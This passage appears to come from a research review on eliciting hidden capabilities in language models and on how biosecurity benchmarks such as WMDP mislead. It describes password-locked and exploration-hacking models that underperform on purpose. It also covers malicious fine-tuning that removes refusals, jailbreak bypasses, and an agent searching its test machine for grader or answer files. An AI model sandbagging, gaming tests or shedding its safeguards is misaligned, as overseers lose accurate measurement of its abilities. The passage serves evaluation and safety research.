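The loss also varied with the type of question, averaging 21.8% across the models on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Without a bypass, reasoning before answering raised the models' scores by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bypasses interfere with reasoning more than with recall, though they caution that five tests are too few to establish this.

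If they are right, WMDP is poorly suited to detecting this sort of damage, because a model could keep its WMDP score and still become worse at planning an experiment. In a preliminary trial on open-ended biology tasks with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average under nine methods, compared with 8 to 15% on the question-and-answer tests. That is much more than the small losses in AgentHarm, but the trial had only 30 tasks per method, and part of the loss may have come about because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the methods to the new setting.

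### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the models still attempted every question but did badly. The score with the password is the ceiling, and an elicitation method succeeds to the extent that it approaches this score without the password.

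The experiments covered writing code, solving MATH problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On tasks that call for a long answer, supervised fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a worked solution.

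Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. This often happened even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password, although the locks were less effective in that version of the experiment.

As in the earlier chess case, the quality of the training examples limited what the training could reveal. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of their full ability.

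Greenblatt and colleagues then used reinforcement learning instead of good examples. They repeatedly sampled answers from the locked model, gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, and trained the model towards the better ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, provided that the model that the locked one imitated could get some answers right.

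On MATH, reinforcement learning worked much less well when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, because there were too few correct answers to reinforce. It recovered nothing when the researchers had trained the model to produce random text whenever the password was absent. Adding some examples of middling quality often solved the problem by giving the model a better starting point for its own attempts.

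The reward in this study depended on correctness, not on a language model's opinion. A program scored explanations of faulty code by how close they were to a reference explanation, and answers to the other tasks were either right or wrong. The study therefore tests whether reinforcement learning can find a hidden ability when the judge has the answers, but not what happens when the judge can be fooled.

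Later researchers have applied the design to reasoning models. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) hid Qwen3-14B's performance on tasks including WMDP's biology questions. Reinforcement learning recovered the hidden performance in some versions of the model but not in others. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered it even in versions where reinforcement learning had failed.

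The score a model gets with the password is a reliable ceiling only if the password restores the model's original behaviour. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), it did so almost perfectly after sufficient training. After only 300 steps, however, the model behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions, with or without the password. An evaluator who didn't check for this would set the ceiling too low and might conclude that an elicitation method had recovered the model's full capability when it had recovered only part of it.

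### How far do the results apply to training with a grader?

These experiments are good evidence that a model can become willing to answer but still answer less well than it could. They do not reliably show how large this shortfall would be after model-graded elicitation.

Most of the bypass methods change only the prompt. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the model having to find the question among extra or disguised text. A model trained with reinforcement learning to answer can be asked the question plainly, which removes this cause of error. But the training changes the model's weights, and any damage from that remains even when the prompt is plain.

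In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, fine-tuning is the closest comparison to model-graded elicitation because both change the weights, and it did not reduce accuracy much. That is only mildly reassuring, because they fine-tuned on correct answers, whereas a model grader may also reward wrong ones.

Refusals taught for an experiment may also be easier to remove than those a developer trains into a model. The password-locked models did not refuse at all. They made weak attempts that reinforcement learning could improve, whereas a model with ordinary safety training may produce only refusals on the questions that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues list this lack of exploration as one reason real models could be harder to elicit than theirs.

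A more direct experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could teach a model to refuse school arithmetic and then run the same reinforcement learning twice, once grading answers with the answer key and once with a model grader that has no key. Suppose the original model scored 94%, the model trained with the key 90%, and the model trained with the grader 70%. The training would have failed to recover 4 points even with perfect grading, and using the model grader instead of the key would have lost another 20.

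## What did the benchmarks show when OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biological risk?

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the company cannot take it back. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this tests only the released version, and a determined attacker could train the refusals away. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

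The concern was that someone could train gpt-oss to reach the "High" capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below that threshold and was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. So if a trained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

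### What OpenAI trained

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They continued gpt-oss's reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, training it to use a web browser, and giving it biology tasks. To avoid helping real attackers, they share only high-level details, and they do not say how they scored compliance.

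The biology tasks included multiple-choice questions and an exercise in finding mistakes that o3 had inserted into published laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues added the exercise because in early trials gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding faults in protocols.

OpenAI trained on questions with known answers, whereas the refusal experiment that Stastny proposed keeps correct answers out of training. A higher score could therefore reflect new learning as well as knowledge the model already had. Training this way is reasonable when the aim is to estimate the worst an attacker could do, since an attacker has no reason to care where the ability came from.

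### Public benchmarks used for training

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on five public sets: WMDP's biology questions, WMDP's chemistry questions, LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios, the biology questions in GPQA, and BioLP-bench, which tests how well models understand laboratory protocols. A high score on any of these could then mean that the model had memorised the answers. A stable score would be no more informative, because memorised answers could hide a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

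Losing WMDP as a test hurt measurement the most, because its biology section has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. The two protocol tests that OpenAI kept for evaluation had 108 and 52 questions, with margins of roughly 9 and 13 points on scores near the expert baselines. If OpenAI had kept a random half of WMDP's biology questions out of training, that half would have had a margin of about 3 points, although some of its questions might have come from the same papers as the training questions.

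GPQA could still be used to check the version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained only to stop refusing. The full training included GPQA's biology questions, so only the physics and chemistry questions were suitable for testing the resulting model.

The tests OpenAI kept out of training were not entirely independent of it either. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, helped write two of them and a training set on tacit knowledge. The questions differed, but a model can learn what particular writers consider a good answer. Training on thousands of multiple-choice questions may also have improved the model's technique on other multiple-choice tests.

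### Results by type of test

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself, and SecureBio contributed four more. The expert baselines in this table come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Type of answer | Expert baseline | Fully trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers | About 20% | Above the baseline |
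| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two baselines |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answers | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both baselines |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |
| SecureBio's four tests | Three multiple-response, one written | Varies | Close to o3 on average |

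Scores changed most on the free-response test, which covers five stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, but during training its score passed the expert baseline. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that a few weeks of training had turned a harmless model into one better than experts.

A model grader marked these answers against detailed rubrics, so the doubts about such graders apply here. As a precaution, OpenAI used a version of o1-preview from before safety measures were added, which was probably less likely to mark an answer down for being harmful. It also compared the grader's verdicts with a biosecurity expert's and revised the rubric in response, but it does not report how often the two agreed. The expert baseline of only 20% may mean that the rubrics reward completeness. A person who answers briefly would lose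 points that a model could collect by covering every item, even if the person understood the subject better.

The multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge does not depend on a grader's opinion. Every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the experts' consensus, which is the option that most of them chose. This supports the view that gpt-oss knew a good deal about laboratory work. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, which used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, the trained model scored one point higher than o3. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 had the highest score, so a one-point lead means very little.

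The results were worse when the model had to find a fault in a protocol and describe the remedy in its own words. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with laboratory experience. It also fell short of the expert level on TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures not available online. Wallace and colleagues had trained the model specifically to find mistakes in protocols, which should have made these tests easier, so these results are more informative than they would be after general training. However, a larger or better training set might have helped.

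The gap between the scores on long and short written answers could be because the grader was too generous with the long answers, or because the model is better at assembling information than at diagnosing a particular failure. The multiple-choice results make the second explanation plausible, since they show substantial knowledge without relying on a grader. But the grader may still have been too generous, because a model can know many of the right options and still make errors in long answers.

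### What do SecureBio's tests add?

SecureBio's tests are useful because OpenAI did not write them. They were the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the 101 text-only questions in the first version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 70 written-answer questions from World-Class Biology. On average across these tests, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

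The gap with DeepSeek could reflect a small advantage for gpt-oss, but a rough calculation suggests that chance could also explain it. If the Human Pathogen test had 100 questions, as its 2026 release does, each model's average across the four tests would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for the difference between two models would be about 7 points if their scores were independent, and about 5 if the scores had a correlation of 0.5.

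The average also mixes World-Class Biology, which is scored against rubrics, with three tests that have fixed answers. Reporting the fixed-answer scores separately gives a better check on an elicitation run.

SecureBio also tested the model manually and gave it some longer tasks. In this work, according to OpenAI, the trained gpt-oss generally performed better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable than o3 and gave less depth. These results compare somewhat less favourably with o3 than the benchmark average does, and may be a better guide to how useful the model would be over a long conversation.

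### Compliance, browsing or knowledge?

Comparing the released gpt-oss with the version trained only to stop refusing shows the effect of compliance, and comparing the second version with the fully trained model shows the combined effect of the browsing and biology training.

On the free-response test, most of the gain probably came from the model no longer refusing to answer. OpenAI reports that the versions of gpt-oss without refusals could all assemble information across the five stages, and so could DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which had no browser and no special training. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks on those three models and sampled repeatedly until they answered. The fully trained gpt-oss did not beat any of them by more than the margin of error. Jailbreaks can make answers worse, so the comparison may understate the other models' knowledge.

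The model rarely refused questions on the other tests, so compliance can explain little of the improvement there. OpenAI checked that it never refused on ProtocolQA, so any gain on that test must have come from the browser, the biology tasks or chance.

Wallace and colleagues give two explanations for the overall gain. With the biology results, they attribute it partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater biological capability. When explaining why the cybersecurity training achieved so little, they say that most of the biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. If the second explanation is right, browsing was probably the main source of improvement on tests the model was already willing to answer. They do not report how much each source contributed.

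When a model finds an answer on a website, its score shows that the model and browser together can answer the question. This matters for estimating risk because an attacker could also connect the model to the internet. But the score doesn't show that the model could have answered without searching. Elicitation meant to reveal what a model was withholding should therefore also include a test with the browser turned off.

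The following invented scores show how to separate some of these effects on a test that the model does not refuse.

| | Browser off | Browser on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 40% | 52% |
| Fully trained | 42% | 60% |

The score rises by 20 points in total, from 40% to 60%. Browser access adds 12 points before any further training. With the browser off, the biology and browsing training adds only 2 points, so the model has learned or revealed little that it can use unaided. The remaining 6 points appear only when the trained model has a browser. It may have become better at searching, or the biology tasks may have taught it what to search for. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need another version trained on browsing without the biology tasks.

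Two smaller experiments give evidence about how much knowledge was left to find. In the first, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each tacit-knowledge question independently and took the most common answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score, so the errors were apparently not occasional slips that voting could correct.

In the second, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had used about half as much of some kinds of biology data when it first trained gpt-oss. After both models had the same training to remove refusals, they performed similarly on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues think this suggests that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two models may differ in other ways that hide the effect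 of the reduced biology data.

### Limits of the study

Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The model had simple tools, and a more elaborate setup, such as several agents sharing a task, might have raised its scores. They also note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, and restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might help more than further reinforcement learning.

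OpenAI acknowledges a bias in its comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. It did not give those models the same training or tools, so it underestimates how capable an attacker could make them, and gpt-oss looks more exceptional than it was. Correcting this bias would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

That conclusion is about marginal risk, the danger that one release adds. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers also need to consider absolute risk. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every release can pass a test of marginal risk while the best available model becomes steadily more dangerous.

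METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. One was to report refusal rates before and after training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI added results for the version of the model with only its refusals removed. METR also asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the exercise with mistakes in protocols.

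METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A single test of 108 questions could therefore strongly influence whether OpenAI called a model High. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models. The external reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

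Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI moved from these scores to its decision. OpenAI told METR it had set internal thresholds for High capability in advance, but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR's review was not fully independent, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, although METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request.

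### Have later developers repeated the exercise?

Neither of Meta's two main reports on open-weight models in 2026 describes malicious fine-tuning. In its May report on Code World Model, Meta says it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It compared Code World Model, as released, with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models, found it no more capable than they were, and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. The tests included three that OpenAI had trained on (WMDP's biology questions, WMDP's chemistry questions and BioLP-bench). Meta could legitimately test with them because it had not used them for malicious fine-tuning. Meta says it intends to try malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

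Comparing released versions takes fewer resources than training them, but it can mislead if some models gain more from training than others. For example, two models that each score 40% as released would look equal, even if fine-tuning would raise one to 45% and the other to 65%.

In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a powerful home computer. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports six biology and chemistry scores and compares them with those of other open models. It mentions safety training but no attempt to undo it.

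| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

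Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open models, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. This is the same marginal argument, with more capable models as the baseline. Checking only whether Kimi K3 scored higher would miss that Muse Glimmer's score on the Human Pathogen test is well above SecureBio's expert reference of 31%.

Outside evaluators have continued to test open models with their safeguards removed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a study in which her team found that several open-weight models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. This makes Meta's assumption of an inexpert user harder to defend, since even someone who could not repeat OpenAI's full training run might manage the first part of it.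 Guerra also calls such tests snapshots, because obtaining information is only one step in a long process that nobody can safely test from end to end.

The gpt-oss results are now an outdated guide to what the best models can do. The fully trained version was roughly level with o3, which had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55 to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Open models have advanced too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot claims its Kimi K3 model performs at the frontier in some areas but concedes that it trails the best closed models overall. The finding that training left gpt-oss below experts at troubleshooting protocols may therefore not hold for Kimi K3.

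For closed models, OpenAI has let SecureBio test versions without refusals before release. This gives SecureBio a reference model, which outside evaluators usually lack. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the proposed public version and a "railfree" one. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also covers a version without biological safeguards. It found that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step beyond earlier ones in biology. OpenAI released the model in November 2026.

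Versions without refusals have become more important because some closed models now refuse to answer benchmark questions. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests. They scored higher than the model under assessment on the questions they answered, but those questions may have been easier than the ones they refused. Giving the full test to a version without refusals would settle this.

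## When does the benchmark itself mislead?

A multiple-choice score can mislead even though it does not depend on a grader's taste for headings or a confident tone. A model can pick the right letter without knowing the subject, and an evaluator who misses this may report knowledge that the model does not have. A model can also know the subject and still be marked wrong, which may lead an evaluator who doesn't notice to conclude that there was nothing to elicit.

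### Picking an answer without the question

Here are four options from an invented test, without their question:

- A. Its salt
- B. Its sugar
- C. Carbon dioxide, which yeast releases as it feeds on sugars in the dough
- D. Steam

Most people would choose C. It is the longest and most specific option, and question writers tend to put more detail into the correct answer because it has to be strictly true.

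WMDP's biology questions have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also showed three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a slightly lower score of 42% for always choosing the longest option. It also reports that options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time.

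These shortcuts can make a WMDP score overstate what a model knows. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions at launch. The usual correction for guessing implies that it knew about 76% of the answers. If a model with no relevant knowledge could reach 54.7% from the options alone, that estimate falls to about 61%.

That estimate is probably too low, because a model can use real knowledge to choose between options. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also pick the can because it knows the other three items do not break down naturally and infers that the question is about recycling. To separate the two cases, *BenchMarker* has models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It flags an item only if the models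 choose correctly and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one.

O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler rule. They removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They then tested their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary text and the others on text without most of the material related to biological threats.

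| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Mildly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models got about half of the guessable questions right, so the full set makes them look more knowledgeable than they are. On the other 868 questions, they scored only 9 or 10 points above random guessing.

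But strict filtering lowered scores by 24 points on the guessable questions and by less than 9 on the rest. If models could get those answers from the form of the options alone, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference. Many of the 405 questions therefore seem to measure knowledge as well as test-taking skill. Discarding them loses some useful evidence, so it is safer to report both scores.

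In an elicitation run, the evaluator can give the options-only test before and after training. Suppose a model's score on the full questions rises from 50% to 58% while its score on the options alone rises from 40% to 48%. The model has probably become better at guessing from the options. If the options-only score stays at 40%, the evaluator can largely rule out better guessing.

There is a little evidence that gains can concentrate in guessable questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports an attempt to reverse unlearning and examines which of WMDP's cybersecurity questions the model then answered better. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose (52%) and in one of the other 7 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance.

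### Shuffling and rewriting the options

Some models favour a particular letter, and shuffling the options reveals this. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that always answers A will be right in only 6 of them. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports 172 WMDP biology questions that gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered correctly in all 24 orders. This rules out a preference for one letter, but not clues in the wording. The model got 39 of those 172 questions right in every order without seeing the question.

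An evaluator can test for length bias by rewriting the options. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the correct option or a wrong one without adding anything that helps answer the question. For example, in a question about the capital of France, the option "Paris" gains a remark about the city's art and food. If accuracy rises when the correct option is longer and falls when a wrong one is, the model is using length as a clue.

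Option length can have a very large effect on scores. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, scored 64.9% on questions about bird photographs when all the options were equally long and 93.4% when the correct one was longer. Telling the model to reject three options instead of choosing one lowered both scores but left a gap of 29 points. The effect may well be smaller for text questions about virology, but the result suggests that better instructions can't make up for poorly written options.

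For medical questions with images, *MedQA-MM* (2026) instructed GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two wrong options until the correct one was no longer the longest. The model had to leave the correct option alone and make no edit if a change might affect the medical meaning. The same caution makes sense for dangerous subjects, where a careless edit could make a wrong option correct and few evaluators would notice.

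A more thorough remedy is to remove the list of options. O'Brien and colleagues did this by scoring each WMDP option separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in this completion format, although they had scored above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Some of that advantage may have come from comparing options, but the completion format is also harder in general.

### Learning how the test works

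A model's score may also rise because it has learned the multiple-choice format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing material on biological threats. On the 868 WMDP questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the mildly filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so these gains of about 2 points could be chance.

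Both models had already seen a lot of similar material, and a model without that experience might gain more. An evaluator can control for this by giving the model the same kind of practice on harmless subjects before the first measurement. Any later rise in score is then less likely to come from familiarity with the format.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more worrying for elicitation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific texts to include false information about biological threats, then added these to the training text. They expected scores on this subject to fall, but training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the texts made the models more attuned to biological concepts and so better able to exploit clues in the tests, but they did not confirm this.

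If they are right, a model that learns from its grader to write fluent but wrong biology could also improve on a biology benchmark. The reward and the benchmark score would then rise together without any gain in correct knowledge, contrary to the usual interpretation. This is a good reason to run the options-only test even when the results look consistent.

### Questions the model has seen before

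Anyone can download WMDP and LAB-Bench, so their questions and answers may end up in a model's training text. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test and would get 60% of the rest right. It will score 68%, and the extra 8 points will not carry over to new questions. Deliberately training a model on a benchmark, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss on WMDP, has the same effect.

Memorisation also complicates the options-only test, because a model that remembers a question may recognise its options. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 for this reason. Its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. It still had the highest options-only score of the three models, so memorisation of WMDP questions is unlikely to explain that score. *BenchMarker*'s method is more vulnerable to memorisation, because a model that has memorised a question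 can also reconstruct it, and the method would then classify the item as sound.

Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model was trained on, so it is hard to say how many points memorisation adds to a WMDP score. The practical control is to compare WMDP with a private test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. If the WMDP score rises by 10 points during a run and the virology score does not change, the evaluator should suspect memorisation or a shortcut. But the virology test is also harder and much smaller, so it could miss a real gain.

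Newly written questions are better still. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues had experts write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the expert had to change several steps. The drawback is that the benchmark is small, because only 52 procedures passed the quality checks.

### Looking the answer up

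A model with a search tool can find public questions during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using Tongyi Deep Research, an open model built to search the web and read what it finds. They gave it six sets of mostly medical questions, with and without search, and checked whether any page it read contained both the question and its answer.

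| Question set | Search off | Search on | Questions with the answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 3% |

When the agent found an answer, it usually used it. On MedMCQA, it eventually answered about 95% of the questions for which it had found an answer correctly. Some websites listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent at first, but it could correct itself after another turn or two. Shuffling the options therefore offers little protection against search.

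Much of the gain from search seems to come from legitimate research. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points even though the agent found answers to only 1% of the questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. They assume that the groups of questions they compare are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on questions where its searches turned up no suspicious websites. If the groups were equally difficult, this would imply that contamination made the agent worse.

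By another rough estimate, questions with leaked answers account for a little over a third of the total gain on MedMCQA. If these questions were of average difficulty, the agent would have got about 72% of them right without search. They make up a quarter of the test, so raising accuracy on them to 95% adds between 5 and 6 points to the score.

In an elicitation run, a model's score can mislead even when the model looks up information legitimately. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models knew little of the biology they were tested on, but did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The simplest control is again to run the test without tools, as Reflection AI did for its biology knowledge tests.

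If search has to stay on, the evaluator can block websites that contain the answers. Wallace and colleagues blocked protocols.io, a site that hosts laboratory procedures, when they tested browsing models on ProtocolQA. To decide which sites to block for their hacking challenges, they had OpenAI's o3 search several times for published solutions. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's answer and most pages that named the challenge. They saw no cheating, and a model that classified the attempts judged that browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time.

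A model limited to reputable sources can still find leaked answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search mainly restricted or curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions, but on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, the leakage rate was 78%. WMDP has a similar weakness. Many of its biology questions came from open-access papers, so a model could find the paper behind a question even if an evaluator blocked every copy of WMDP.

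Some models also look for help on the computer where the test is running. In a DNA design task, Reflection AI's Beam searched for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Evaluators should keep the answer key off that computer and read the logs of what the model did.

### Low scores despite real knowledge

Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This is reasonable if the model tried to answer and the scoring program could parse its answers. If either condition fails, the score may be a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

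Models rarely refuse WMDP questions in their usual multiple-choice form, but they can start refusing when an evaluator removes the answer options. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared the two forms on all 3,668 WMDP questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice form. Llama often refused the open-ended form, and Qwen refused it much less often. Both models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

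A control for one error can cause another. An evaluator who removes the answer options to prevent shortcuts, and counts refusals as wrong answers, will see the score fall and may attribute the whole fall to losing the shortcuts, when refusals caused part of it. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem because their models never wrote an answer and so could not refuse.

The two teams also dealt differently with questions that make no sense without their options. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 biology questions, while Epifantsev and colleagues reworded 830 questions across the three subjects. Leaving questions out changes the mix of questions, and rewording them can change their difficulty. Either way, the evaluator should use the same questions when comparing the two forms.

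Unreadable answers, such as those with the stray dollar sign in Reflection AI's tests, and answers that reach the length limit before the model states its choice cause a similar error. Reflection AI gave these cut-off answers no credit. If training makes a model reason for longer, it may run out of space on questions it could have answered. The evaluator can detect this by counting cut-off answers separately and rerunning them with a higher limit.

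Training can also damage a model's general ability and hide knowledge it had before. In O'Brien and colleagues' work, training on multiple-choice questions raised WMDP scores by about 2 points but lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points, even though the questions came from MMLU's own training set. If a model's arithmetic gets worse along with its biology, the lower biology score is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge before training.

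Missing images can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model cannot process images and gets 52% of the Virology Capabilities Test's text-only questions right, as Beam did. If the evaluator marks all 172 image questions wrong, the model will score about 20% on the whole test, slightly below the experts' average on the text-only questions. Evaluators should report the two types of question separately and check that the images actually reached the model.

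A test can also be too easy to show a gain. Gemini Deep Research scored 97% on 100 MedQA questions without search and only 99% with it, even though it visited pages with the answers to 60 of them. A real gain in knowledge would have been just as hard to see. Reflection AI's DNA design task was also too easy, with 11 of 13 models solving all ten problems in at least one of three attempts. Scores on WMDP's biology questions are near their ceiling too. A harder test, on which the reference model still gets many questions wrong, would fix this.

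A low score can also be deliberate. Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that some models trained to underperform kept their WMDP accuracy low throughout reinforcement learning, even though they could answer the questions.

### Which control reveals which error?

Besides elicitation studies, the table includes unlearning studies and reports on new models, because most elicitation studies use only some of these controls.

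| What distorts the score | Control that reveals it | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the length or wording of options | Options-only test, rewritten options or completion-style questions | O'Brien and colleagues; *MedQA-MM* |
| Preference for one letter | Shuffled options | *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* |
| Familiarity with the format | Practice on harmless questions before the first measurement | O'Brien and colleagues, in a similar test |
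| Questions seen in training | Private or newly written questions | Wallace and colleagues |
| Answers found by searching | Runs without tools, blocked websites and search logs | Wallace and colleagues; Reflection AI; Wang and colleagues |
| Refusals counted as errors | Separate refusal count, or a version without refusals | Nikolić and colleagues; Wallace and colleagues |
| Unreadable or cut-off answers | Separate count and corrected answer extraction | Reflection AI; Meta, for extraction |
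| Damage from training | Test on an unrelated subject | Nikolić and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |
| Missing images | Separate scores for text and image questions | Reflection AI, for text only |
| A test at its ceiling | Harder test | Meta, which ran SecureBio's tests as well as WMDP |
| Deliberate underperformance | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Jang and colleagues; Greenblatt and colleagues |

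Among the elicitation studies, Wallace and colleagues used the widest range of controls, mainly against search, refusals and familiar questions. They also replaced ProtocolQA's options with short written answers, which prevents a model from guessing from the options but requires a model grader again (GPT-4o). Nikolić and colleagues concentrated on refusals and training damage, and their arithmetic problems had no options to exploit.

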